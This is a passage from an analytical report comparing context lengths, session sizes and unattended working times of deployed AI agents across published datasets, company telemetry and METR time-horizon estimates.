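| *SWE-chat* | Almost 18,000 sessions | Developers opted in | Yes | Yes |
| *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* | 14,789 sessions, plus 5,785 from *SWE-chat* | Public files, no opt-in for most | Yes | Not mentioned |

By far the largest set of released logs comes from *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026). GitHub shows the logs of its cloud agents to anyone who visits a public project, and Richards and colleagues downloaded them from 40,565 projects, covering May 2025 to September 2026. Nearly all are from Copilot's cloud agent, which the week of Copilot telemetry left out. At least 56% of turns used Claude models.

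The cloud agent averaged 45.6 tool uses per turn, compared with 10.8 for the agents in *TraceLab*, perhaps because people hand it a whole task and come back when it is done. It had fewer turns per session, 1.7 compared with 9.2. Richards and colleagues do not report context lengths, but they include the token usage of every step, so others could calculate them. That would give the first distribution of context lengths across tens of thousands of projects with the text available to explain it.

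The developers never agreed to be in this dataset. Richards and colleagues point out that GitHub's rules allow the collection of public data, and say they left out names and email addresses. But the dataset still pairs GitHub usernames with the full text of developers' requests to the agent.

*SWE-chat* (2026) instead relied on volunteers, developers in more than 700 public projects who had turned on Entire, a tool that records sessions with Claude Code, Codex and several other agents. The records include token usage and, for some agents, the transcripts of subagents. These developers are early adopters, and Richards and colleagues argue that the method also favours successful sessions, because developers have to save the log alongside their code. If people abandon long sessions that go badly, *SWE-chat* could miss some of the longest contexts.

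*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines part of *SWE-chat* with chat histories found by searching GitHub. A tool called SpecStory had saved these histories as text files, which developers then published with their projects. The histories are useful for studying what users and agents write to each other, but less useful for measuring context length. They don't include token counts, so an analyst would have to estimate how many tokens the standing instructions, tool descriptions and anything else missing from the file took up.

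Individual users can also publish their own logs through Hugging Face's *Agent Traces on the Hub* (2026), which since April 2026 has accepted unprocessed session files from Claude Code, Codex and a smaller agent called Pi. Trace Commons, a non-profit, collects donated sessions there. Unprocessed logs keep the provider's token counts, but they also keep everything the agent read, which may include passwords or other people's private code. Donors therefore have good reason to withhold their work sessions, so donated logs may come mostly from hobby and open-source projects.

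## Research, office and general-purpose agents

Agents that search company documents, answer office workers' questions or run scheduled jobs are less well documented publicly than coding agents. Microsoft can't release its records without exposing confidential client data, and Ant Group has announced a release but not yet made one, so outsiders must rely on the summary figures in the companies' papers.

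### How a research agent's context grows

In October 2026, Arya and colleagues published a study of four applications in Microsoft 365. They focus on Deep Research, which answers a question through a long loop of model calls and searches of a company's own information. They compare it with Enterprise Chat, which also uses tools but usually answers after a few steps.

| | Deep Research | Enterprise Chat | Enterprise Assistant |
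|---|---|---|---|
| Period covered | 8 days | 24 hours | 8 days |
| Sessions | 691,293 | 13.2 million | 23,538 |
| Model calls | 17.0 million | 104.0 million | 217,106 |
| Mean turns per session | 2.62 | 2.29 | – |
| Mean calls per turn | 9.38 | 2.49 | – |
| Median calls per session | 13 | 3 | 1 |

The fourth application, a coding agent, logs tool uses and other events instead of model calls. Its token counts accumulate over the session, so they don't show the length of any one context. The paper's abstract gives Enterprise Chat a median of 333 calls per session, which must be a misprint for 3. The trace averages fewer than eight calls per session, which would be impossible if half of the sessions had 333 or more.

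Deep Research and Enterprise Chat sessions have almost the same number of user messages, but Deep Research makes almost four times as many calls between messages. The longest 1% of Deep Research sessions have more than 160 calls, compared with more than 52 for Enterprise Chat.

The median Deep Research context is 9,764 tokens long at the first call of a session, 41,045 at the 11th and 68,118 at the 30th. It grows by about 3,100 tokens per call up to the 11th call and by about 1,400 per call between the 11th and the 30th.

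This curve alone does not prove that contexts grow, because only long sessions reach call 30. Half the sessions have ended by call 13 and are missing from the later points. Suppose that two sessions stay at 10K tokens and end after ten calls, while a third stays at 60K for 30 calls. The median rises from 10K at the first call to 60K at the 30th, although no context has grown. Plotting only the sessions with at least 30 calls, from their first call on, would rule this out, but the paper does not do so.

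### From gigabytes back to tokens

The answer is in a different part of the paper, where Arya and colleagues estimate how much memory it would take to keep each session's context ready for reuse. Microsoft keeps its models confidential, so they assume that every model needs as much memory per token as Llama-2-70B, a public model from Meta. That model has 80 layers. For each token, each layer stores two sets of 8 × 128 numbers, at two bytes per number:

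80 × 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token

They multiply this per-token size by the largest context in the session, so dividing their estimates by the per-token size gives the peak context. One GiB (2³⁰ bytes) holds about 3,277 tokens.

| Deep Research sessions | Estimated memory | Peak context |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 25.7 GiB | 84K tokens |
| 90th percentile | 59.2 GiB | 194K tokens |
| 99th percentile | 81.6 GiB | 267K tokens |

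The memory figures would be wrong for a model with a different design, but the token counts would not, because the assumption cancels out.

The medians of 9,764 for the first call and 84K for the peak cover the same Deep Research sessions, since every session has both. The difference therefore comes from contexts growing a lot within sessions, not from short sessions dropping out.

The 99th percentile is only 1.4 times the 90th, while the 90th is 2.3 times the median. A context window limit may have cut off the top of the distribution, as it did for Codex, but people outside Microsoft can't check this without knowing which models the application used.

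### Why the contexts also shrink

The median session peaks at 84K tokens, but the median context at call 30 is 68K, even though sessions that reach call 30 are longer than most. This could happen if contexts grow and shrink during a session and are often at a low point by call 30.

In 90.9% of sessions with more than one call, at least one call has a shorter context than the call before it. The median reduction cuts the context to 23.7% of its previous length. The logs do not record the reasons for these reductions.

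Arya and colleagues consider compaction near the limit of the context window a plausible cause of the reductions. The reductions are about the size compaction would produce, since the median compaction in GitHub Copilot leaves about 27% of the context. But they happen too often to fit this explanation, because only 7.8% of Copilot sessions compact at all, and half of Deep Research sessions never exceed 84K tokens, well below the limit of most current models.

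Switching between models better explains most of the reductions. Deep Research uses heavyweight models to carry the main history and lighter ones for planning and small subtasks. When a lighter model with short instructions follows a heavyweight model with a long context, the logged context length drops sharply. It rises again when the heavyweight model resumes, and nothing has been lost from the main history. The heavyweight models account for 67% of all context tokens in Deep Research, or 90% if the reasoning models count as heavyweight too.

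If this is right, the curve by call number mixes two kinds of context, and its median describes neither well. The median peak of 84K is then a better guide to how much history the main model handles in an ordinary session.

Research agents can also be built to accumulate almost no history. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, ran an open-source research agent in the laboratory. It could reuse 1% or less of its input from the cache because it keeps restructuring its context, whereas Microsoft's Deep Research reuses 80%. The growth in Microsoft's data therefore reflects one design and may not occur in other research agents.

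### Contexts in Enterprise Chat

Arya and colleagues write that the median Deep Research session needs about 2.5 times as much memory as the median Enterprise Chat session. That puts the median peak in Enterprise Chat at roughly 34K tokens.

Sessions open at the same moment have much longer contexts than this on average. At the busiest point, the open Deep Research sessions would have needed 501.8 TB, and there were never more than 11,358 of them at once, so the average was at least 44 GB per session. That corresponds to a mean peak context of at least 135K tokens. For Enterprise Chat, the same calculation with 9,749 TB and about 349,000 open sessions gives around 85K tokens.

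Both figures are far above the medians for all sessions, partly because a few very long contexts pull up a mean. A session open for six hours is also much more likely to be counted at any given moment than one that lasts a minute, and sessions with many calls tend to be open longer and have higher peaks. A company estimating how much memory its servers need should use the higher figures, but they would mislead a designer who wants to imitate the average user's session.

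Enterprise Chat reads only 27% of its context from the cache, partly because 64% of its calls go to a different model than the previous call did. A lot of the input logged as new is therefore history from earlier calls.

### A few sessions hold most of the tokens

Zheng and colleagues studied 11.69 million model calls made over two weeks on Ant Group's platform for general-purpose agents. The median context length was 70K tokens and the 90th percentile was 229K. The median output was 188 tokens.

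The median is almost the same as Copilot's 68K, but it may not be a good guide to office work, because the platform also handles coding and software testing and the paper does not break the calls down by type of work. The mix of tool uses looks a lot like a coding agent's, with commands making up 52%, searching and reading 29%, editing and writing 8%, and web tools less than 1%.

Gretz, Halfon and colleagues (2026) report a similar range at IBM in *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads*. In what they describe as a typical agentic workload, the median call has between 50K and 100K input tokens. They also released 10,056 full sessions averaging 24 calls each, but these come from agents working on six benchmarks, not from real use.

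At Ant Group, the median session has two calls, the 95th percentile has 76 and the 99th has 250. The busiest 5% of sessions make more than half of all calls, so the median context of 70K tokens mostly describes those sessions. Zheng and colleagues do not report the peak context of the median session, which could be much shorter than 70K.

Context storage is even more concentrated. Zheng and colleagues measured it by multiplying the length of each context by the time it had to remain available. Sessions that ranked in the top 20% for all three of storage, newly processed input and output were 14.3% of the total but accounted for 98.5% of storage and 92.3% of newly processed input.

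Alibaba's data show a similar pattern for coding agents. *SMETRIC* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed sessions from 10:00 to 12:00 on 29 May 2026 on two large server clusters that run a paid coding service. In both clusters, the top 25% of sessions used more than 80% of the tokens. The paper's main results include no percentiles for context length.

Wang and colleagues partly reconstructed those sessions from coded versions of the text, because requests to Alibaba's service are not labelled by session. They count subagents' sessions separately, which adds many small sessions and makes the distribution look more uneven. The two-hour window makes it look more even by cutting the longest sessions short. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

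### Tasks that start automatically

Many tasks on Ant Group's platform start without a person, for example on a schedule. They are lighter than the tasks that people start:

| | Started by a user | Started automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks | 64.2% | 35.8% |
| Calls per task: median | 2 | 2 |
| Calls per task: 90th percentile | 12 | 5 |
| Calls per task: 99th percentile | 39 | 16 |
| Context length: 25th percentile | 32.2K | 23.3K |
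| Context length: median | 52.0K | 27.4K |
| Context length: 75th percentile | 76.5K | 38.0K |
| Task duration: median | 21.1 seconds | 7.6 seconds |
| Task duration: 99th percentile | 24.5 minutes | 5.1 minutes |

Half of the calls in automatic tasks have contexts in a narrow range, between 23.3K and 38.0K tokens. Many of these tasks repeat the same job, and 88.3% of the recurring ones belong to groups that typically run at least every 30 minutes. Each run probably starts with the same instructions and tool descriptions and finishes before adding much to the context.

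However, both medians in the table are below the overall median of 70K, so the comparison must leave out a large number of calls, most likely long ones. At least half of the calls in each group have contexts of 52.0K or less. If the two groups included every call, the overall median could not be higher than 52.0K.

Zheng and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, but they mention in a caption about tool use that their overall figures and their task figures come from separate populations. The tool shares confirm this, because editing and writing make up 7.6% of tool uses overall, which is higher than in both user-started tasks (6.8%) and automatic ones (2.5%). The overall figure therefore cannot be a weighted average of the other two.

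Another part of the paper makes it possible to estimate how many calls are missing. Zheng and colleagues sort tasks by whether they contain a single call, a chain of calls or a branching structure. Subtracting the other two types from 100% leaves single-call tasks with 52.6% of tasks and 15.3% of calls. Each of these tasks has exactly one call, so the average over all tasks must be 52.6 ÷ 15.3, or about 3.4 calls. With 1.42 million tasks, that makes 4.9 million calls, only about 40% of the trace. (A share of 52.6% does not quite fit with a median of two calls per task, but using 50% instead hardly changes the result.)

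For the overall median to reach 70K, at least half of the calls missing from the table must have contexts longer than that. A rough interpolation between the table's percentiles suggests that about two thirds of them do. The table is still reasonable evidence that automatic tasks have shorter contexts than user-started ones, since both columns seem to come from the same subset. But 52.0K is probably too low for user-started work on the platform as a whole, and there is no way to tell whether the missing calls would widen or narrow the gap.

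### Personal assistants

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people use for messages, scheduling, looking things up and automating routine work. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 177,481 OpenClaw sessions and 75,076 Claude Code sessions over six weeks. Most of the sessions ran on models from ByteDance, where many of the researchers work.

At the final turn, the mean context was 43,020 tokens in OpenClaw, a personal assistant, and 62,309 in Claude Code, a coding agent. Few studies compare a coding agent with another kind of agent in this way. OpenClaw's contexts were about 30% shorter, a smaller difference than one might expect between managing a calendar and working on a large codebase.

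Users wrote 30.8% of the input turns in OpenClaw. The software generated the rest, including reminders and "heartbeats", which are regular prompts to check whether anything needs doing. An assistant can therefore build up a long history while its user is away.

These averages don't measure the extremes. An assistant that runs for weeks might reach its context limit many times and still end with a context of ordinary length.

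Chang and colleagues also had a day of records from an assistant similar to OpenClaw, along with a search agent and a coding agent. They used the assistant and search agent records only to study repeated web requests. The search agent made 373,678 searches in 141,376 sessions, an average of 2.6 per session. The assistant data cover only the 2,386 sessions in which it fetched at least one web page. Neither set includes context lengths.

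The coding agent's records cover 35,037 sessions and contain 3,170 compactions, so at most 9% of sessions had one. Each compaction read 176K tokens on average, with a 99th percentile of 438K, which should be close to the context lengths at which compaction happened. In 99% of cases, compaction removed more than 70% of the context.

In one example session, the agent's standing instructions and tool descriptions made up 99.7% of the first context. By step 261 the context had reached 166,721 tokens, of which 84.3% was history and the other 26K or so were instructions, tool descriptions and the user's messages. The history grew by an average of about 540 tokens per step, less than a third of the growth that Zhu and colleagues measured in Claude Code and Codex. This is only one session, and if the context was compacted along the way, the actual growth was higher than this average.

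The median session in this trace spent 20% of its lifetime running the model or tools. The pattern is similar in Microsoft's Deep Research, where pauses between turns make up 7% of the gaps between calls but 92.6% of the idle time. The longest gap lasted 7.9 days.

### Customer service, browsers and computer use

Customer-service agents are among the most widely deployed, but the best available data on them don't include token counts. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) examined conversations with an agent that handles card deliveries at Nubank, a digital bank. The median conversation has three customer messages. Only one message was sent in 24.3% of conversations, and the 95th percentile is ten.

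The median Copilot session also has three turns, but sessions with the same number of turns can have very different context lengths. A customer-service agent might look up one delivery record between messages, while a coding agent might read a dozen files. The paper reports only the number of turns and words, and estimating Nubank's context lengths would also require the size of the agent's instructions and of the records it retrieves.

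There seems to be no public data on context length in real use for agents that operate a web browser or a whole computer, but benchmarks give a rough idea. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), seven models each attempted 200 computer-use tasks. The models' averages ranged from 6 to 20 steps and from 84K to 263K cumulative input tokens per task. If each step is one model call, the average context was only 13K to 20K tokens.

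These contexts are short partly because the tasks are short. The model with the highest total, UI-TARS, averaged exactly 20.00 steps, so it probably hit a 20-step limit on every task. Comparing flights or filling in a long series of forms could easily take more than 20 steps.

The format in which an agent receives the screen can affect context length as much as the number of steps does. Chang and colleagues tested a browser agent that received each page as an accessibility tree, a structured text outline originally meant for screen readers. When they added the page's HTML and a screenshot, the input per step became 4.8 times as large.

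## Model gateways and monitoring services: the trend over time

Showing how context lengths have changed over the years takes more than a single week of data from one product. Model gateways and monitoring services have longer records, and both cover many applications and models. A gateway passes an application's calls to the model the developer has chosen. A monitoring service receives a report of each call from the application, so developers can track errors and costs.

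### What a gateway records

OpenRouter is a gateway to more than 300 models. Its log records each call separately, with the time, the model, the token counts and whether the call ended in a tool request. The entries usually don't show which calls belong to the same session, so ten calls from an agent whose context grows from 20K to 38K tokens look much like ten calls with unrelated documents. Gateway data can therefore show the context length of each call, but not the peak context or the number of turns in a session.

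*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two years of these records, covering billions of calls and more than 100 trillion tokens. Its authors work for OpenRouter and for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter, so both companies have a commercial interest in the growth the paper describes.

The researchers had no access to the text of the calls, so they relied on labels to find out what people used the models for. The labels came from an automatic classifier that OpenRouter runs on about 0.25% of calls, from users who share data in return for a discount. The classifier reads at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, or roughly 250 tokens. An agent's context starts with its standing instructions, so the label probably reflects the type of agent more than the task. For example, the classifier might label a coding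 agent's call as programming even when the agent is tidying up a spreadsheet.

### From 750 tokens to 68,000

Between early 2024 and late 2025, the average prompt on OpenRouter grew from around 1.5K tokens to over 6K. The average output grew from about 150 tokens to 400, mostly because of reasoning tokens.

Aubakirova and colleagues date the growth in prompt length from early 2024 in a chart caption, which would mean a doubling about every 11 months, but in the text they describe it as happening "over the past year". They also put the average length of prompt and output together at just over 5,400 tokens in late 2025, which is less than their figure for the prompt alone, perhaps because the two figures cover slightly different periods. The increase was probably between threefold and fourfold.

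For an earlier comparison, Liu and colleagues cite *ModServe* and *DynamoLLM*, two 2025 papers on calls to production services before coding agents made up much of the traffic. The median prompt was 750 tokens for text-only calls and 1,050 for calls that could also include images or other media. The median outputs were 105 and 80 tokens, respectively.

| Calls | Date | Measure | Input tokens per call |
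|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only calls | Published 2025 | Median | 750 |
| Calls with images or other media | Published 2025 | Median | 1,050 |
| OpenRouter, all uses | Early 2024 | Mean | About 1,500 |
| OpenRouter, all uses | Late 2025 | Mean | Over 6,000 |
| OpenRouter, programming | 2025 | "Routinely" exceeded | 20,000 |
| GitHub Copilot | June 2026 | Median | 68,000 |

The Copilot median is about 90 times the text-only median, but this compares a coding agent with a mixture of mostly simpler applications, so it doesn't show that any one kind of call grew 90-fold. The difference is larger per user message. A chatbot normally answers a message with one call, while Copilot reads a median of 227.6K cumulative tokens per turn, about 300 times the text-only median.

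Tool use also grew on OpenRouter. In early 2025, a few models accounted for most of it, mainly GPT-4o mini and two generations of Claude, but by the middle of the year developers were using tools with many more models. Aubakirova and colleagues measure tool use as the share of all tokens that belong to calls ending in a tool request. This share can rise because more calls end in tool requests or because those calls get longer. It excludes the last call of every agent turn, which ends in an answer.

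### How an average of 6K fits with coding agents

Most calls on OpenRouter probably have nothing to do with coding agents, which would explain why the average is only 6K tokens when a typical coding-agent call has ten times as many.

By late 2025, programming accounted for just over half of all tokens. If the average programming call had 20K tokens and the average call overall had 6K, programming would have made up about 15% of calls (0.5 × 6 ÷ 20), and the other 85% would have averaged about 3.5K tokens. Many of those other calls were roleplay and interactive fiction, which made up more than half of the tokens on open-weight models, or about a sixth of all tokens on the platform.

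The programming calls also mix single questions about a few lines of code with long agent sessions. If a quarter of them had 68K tokens, like the median Copilot call, and the rest had 4K, the average would be 20K. Agent calls that long would then make up only about 4% of all calls on OpenRouter. The real split is unknown because Aubakirova and colleagues give averages without percentiles.

The ratio of input to output tokens was about 15 to 1 on OpenRouter and 275 to 1 in Copilot, which also suggests that agents made only a minority of OpenRouter's calls. The comparison is rough because OpenRouter's output includes reasoning tokens and Copilot's does not, but that difference is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

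OpenRouter's customers are also self-selected. People who use Copilot or Claude Code through a subscription mostly reach the models directly, so a gateway misses much of the heaviest coding use. Free offers can change the mix of uses within weeks. In late November 2025, xAI's traffic on OpenRouter shifted from mostly programming to a broader range of uses. Aubakirova and colleagues think this happened because some consumer apps had started offering an xAI model for free.

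This casts doubt on one of the study's main conclusions, that the median request is now part of an agent-like loop. The evidence is mostly shares of tokens, which give long calls more weight. If programming was only about 15% of calls, the median request could be part of a loop only if agents also made a large share of the calls for other purposes. a16z's *State of AI*, a shorter account of the study, adds that sessions have more turns, but the study contains no figures for sessions.

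### OpenRouter's figures for 2026

OpenRouter's traffic has grown so much that the 2025 averages may no longer describe it. According to OpenRouter's public rankings from October 2026, the ten most used models processed about 121 trillion tokens in a week, more than the 2025 study's whole dataset. Free versions of two models processed 15% of those 121 trillion tokens.

The rankings sort calls by length but don't include an average prompt length. In the week beginning 19 October, about 4.5 billion calls fell into a group labelled "10K", whose limits the page does not define. If 10K is the upper limit, these calls held at most 45 trillion tokens, and well over half of all tokens must have come from longer calls. If 10K is the lower limit, at least 4.5 billion calls that week were longer than 10K tokens. Long calls are a large part of the traffic on either reading, but neither gives a median.

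Better figures may be possible with data from OpenRouter, which lets anyone with an account download daily token totals by context length. These would give a rough distribution weighted by tokens. OpenRouter also groups calls into sessions for some agent programs, but so far it publishes only the cost of those sessions. The token counts depend on how each provider divides text into tokens, so the average can change when customers switch providers, even if the text stays the same.

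Agents have overtaken human users in total tokens, according to OpenRouter data reported in PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops*. In August 2026, agents used nearly five times as many tokens as human users and about 14 times as many as agents had used in February. The article does not explain how OpenRouter distinguishes agents from human users.

Unless human use nearly tripled between February and August, these two ratios also imply that agents were still using fewer tokens than people in February, two months after Aubakirova and colleagues had called agentic use "the new default".

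More than 85% of the agents' tokens were cached input, close to the share in Copilot. PPC Land also reports that cached tokens account for nearly all of the relative growth. That could happen if contexts got longer, or if agents made more calls with contexts of the same length.

### Companies that build their own AI applications

Datadog, which sells software for monitoring applications, published *State of AI Engineering* in 2026 using records from more than a thousand customers that run language models in their products or internal systems. Datadog averaged the tokens per call within each company and then compared the companies. Over a year, the average more than doubled for the median company and quadrupled for the company at the 90th percentile. The report's text does not include the underlying token counts.

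Each company counts once, so a few very large customers can't have produced the increase in the median, though they could have on OpenRouter. The pace is similar to OpenRouter's, where prompt length doubled about every 11 months if the growth began in early 2024. The 90th percentile grew about twice as fast as the median, so the gap between companies also widened.

Most of these applications don't look much like coding agents. Datadog estimates that system prompts made up 69% of all input tokens in March 2026, compared with 14% in Copilot, which suggests that little history builds up in these applications. If their system prompts were about as long as Copilot's (very roughly 9.5K tokens), the whole context would be about 14K tokens.

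The 69% figure is approximate. To avoid handling sensitive text, Datadog counted characters and divided by four, and it relied on the label each application attached to a message. Some developers may put retrieved documents or earlier conversation into the system prompt, which would inflate the system prompt's share.

Other figures in the report also suggest short interactions:

- Only 28% of calls read anything from the cache, even among models that support caching. In Copilot, more than 80% of calls took at least 90% of their input from it.
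- In applications that Datadog classifies as agentic, 59% of requests led to a single service call, and only 18% led to three or more.
- The most common model in March 2026 was still GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already removed from ChatGPT.

The low cache use may partly reflect poor prompt design. According to Datadog, a common cause is the prompt's layout, such as placing variable content too early. The cache figure is therefore weaker evidence of short sessions than the other two figures.

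### Longer calls or a different mix of uses

Average prompt length can rise because prompts get longer within each type of call, or because people make more of the types of call that already had long prompts. The published data are enough to roughly separate these two causes for OpenRouter.

Growth in programming use can't explain the whole rise in average tokens per call, from 1.5K in early 2024 to 6K in late 2025. About half of the tokens in late 2025 came from other uses. Divided among all calls on the platform, those tokens come to about 3K per call. Non-programming calls were only some of those calls, so they must have averaged at least about 3K each, twice the early 2024 average for all uses.

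If we assume that programming calls averaged 20K in late 2025 and that every kind of call averaged 1.5K at the start, then about 1.7K of the total 4.5K increase came from longer calls outside programming, and the remaining 2.8K, or about 60%, came from programming.

OpenRouter has had consistent labels only since May 2025, so it is not possible to say how much of that 60% came from longer programming calls and how much from more of them. Aubakirova and colleagues write that programming rose from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to over 50% by the end of the year. They don't explain the source of the 11% figure, which predates the consistent labels, or give the length of programming calls at that time.

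The other 40% may also reflect a change in tasks rather than longer prompts for the same tasks. Calls outside programming range from one-line questions to the analysis of long documents, and people may have shifted toward long documents. Aubakirova and colleagues report that prompt lengths in these categories stayed relatively flat after spring 2025, so most of this growth probably happened earlier.

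Datadog's data don't show whether individual applications' calls got longer, because a company's average can double just from adding an agent alongside an existing chatbot. The report also doesn't specify whether Datadog followed the same companies throughout the year. If companies with longer prompts joined, they could have raised the median without any change at the others.

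## Anthropic's data on how long agents work without a person

Anthropic timed turns in interactive Claude Code sessions for a February 2026 study. The study provides the best-known figures on how long an agent works before a person steps in, which token counts don't show.

### The typical turn and the longest ones

Anthropic times each turn from when Claude starts working until Claude finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was similarly stable. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, apparently to about 42 minutes.

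Claude Code is not unusual in having short turns. The median Copilot turn in June 2026 lasted 63 seconds.

The figures leave out scripts that run Claude Code unattended, which may include some of the longest runs. They may also count some waiting as work. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, and Anthropic does not say in the main text whether the measured time includes the wait for an answer. If it does, a 45-minute turn could be five minutes of work and 40 minutes of waiting. In Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which also uses Claude Code telemetry, a turn runs from one human input to the next. If Jellyfish counts an approval as input, its durations would not be comparable with Anthropic's.

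### What one turn in a thousand can show

Claude Code sessions typically have about four turns, so a kind of turn that occurs once in a thousand turns would appear in at most one session in 250. The median Copilot user takes 11 turns a week and at that rate would see such a turn about once every 21 months. A user at the 90th percentile takes 74 turns a week and would see one about every three months.

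Most of the long turns probably come from a few heavy users. The percentile shows that some people let Claude Code work for 45 minutes or more, and that this became more common. It doesn't show how many people do this or how long the turns beyond that threshold last.

The median could have stayed steady even if individual users' turns changed in length. Suppose that at first all turns come from experienced users, and half of them last more than 45 seconds. Some months later, 60% of these users' turns last that long, but newcomers now take half of all turns, and only 40% of theirs last that long. Half of all turns still last more than 45 seconds, so the median has not changed.

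The longest turns can get longer at the same time. Say the share of turns that exceed 25 minutes rises from one in a thousand to four in a thousand among experienced users, and is zero among newcomers. If each group accounts for half of all turns, the overall share is two in a thousand, which puts the 99.9th percentile above 25 minutes.

New users can also lower the 99.9th percentile without anyone changing their habits. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. If the new users had accounted for half of all turns and none of the very long ones, the 99.9th percentile for everyone would have equaled the earlier users' 99.8th percentile, which is lower than their 99.9th. Anthropic suggests that this kind of shift is one reason for the decline after mid-January, and that another is people returning from the holidays and replacing hobby projects with more narrowly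 defined work.

### Actions per prompt

Anthropic's later data also suggest that the mix of users matters. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions by about 235,000 users from October 2025 to April 2026. It gives no turn durations, but each prompt led to about 10 actions on average, and sometimes over 100.

Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale. A novice's prompt typically led to 5 actions and 600 words of output, and an expert's to 12 actions and 3,200 words. An influx of novices could therefore hold down the length of the typical turn.

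Much of this gap comes from differences in what people work on. After controlling for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, Anthropic found 9% more actions and 13% more output for each step up the scale. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 40% more actions and 60% more output, compared with 140% and over 400% without the controls.

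The number of actions per turn also depends on who makes the decisions. Claude took about eight when users made more than 80% of the decisions about how to do the work, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the decisions about what to do.

These counts give a rough estimate of context length. A session of four turns with 10 actions each has 40 actions. If each action took one model call and added 1.7K tokens, the average growth in *TraceLab*, the session would add about 70K tokens to its opening context. Starting from 20K, it would end at around 90K, well below the median of 126K cached tokens per Claude Code call in *TraceLab*. The estimate is probably somewhat high, since an agent can take several actions in one call. It supports the suspicion that the developers in *TraceLab* are heavier users than most.

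### METR's time horizon

Anthropic compares its turn durations with the much longer "time horizons" that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates for new models. The two are easy to confuse because both are given in minutes and hours.

For METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success, *p*, from the human time, *t*:

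*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* ln *t*))

The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half, or e^(*a*/*b*). The formula does not include the time the agent took. METR says the horizon is not the length of time agents can act autonomously.

Anthropic cites METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 alongside its own 99.9th percentile of about 42 minutes. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent seven times faster would finish a task that takes a person five hours in about 43 minutes, which would eliminate the apparent gap between the two figures.

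METR's estimates have grown a lot since then, reaching about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and advises against taking the number literally. METR (2026) noted in March that its set of about 230 tasks had become too easy and that none took longer than 30 hours. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

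METR added longer and more open-ended tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). The length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Going from five hours to a 40-hour week takes three doublings, or about 11 months at that rate, which fits the time between the two measurements.

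The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but systematic errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

An hour of human time also doesn't always mean the same difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

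### Could agents work alone for longer?

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. One argument is that the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, as expected if people were gradually learning to trust existing models. Another is that people approve fewer individual actions as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic therefore thinks they still supervise the agent, but by watching its work and stepping in when needed.

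The steady growth is weaker evidence than it seems. A jump after a model release would look gradual in Anthropic's chart, because the chart shows a seven-day average and people don't all switch to a new model on the day it is released. The newsletter Latent Space interprets the end of the chart as a rebound caused by the release of Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also found that Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The company released new models during those months, so staff may have intervened less because the models had improved.

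The comparison with METR adds little. Anthropic concludes in the main text that both metrics together suggest people give models less latitude than the models can handle, but it says in a footnote that it does not attempt to reason across the two metrics.

Turns can also be short for good reasons. Many requests are small, such as a question about what a function does, and should take only seconds to answer. Stopping early can prevent wasted work. Claude most often stopped itself to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), and users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%).

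A 50% success rate is also a poor basis for leaving an agent alone. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who can't tell in advance which kind of task they have should probably check in within the agent's first hour of work.

Real work may also be harder than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with METR horizons estimated from an index of general AI capability. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam's figures imply internal horizons of about 12 and nine minutes, respectively. The comparison depends on how well the index predicts METR's results, and some of the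 internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone.

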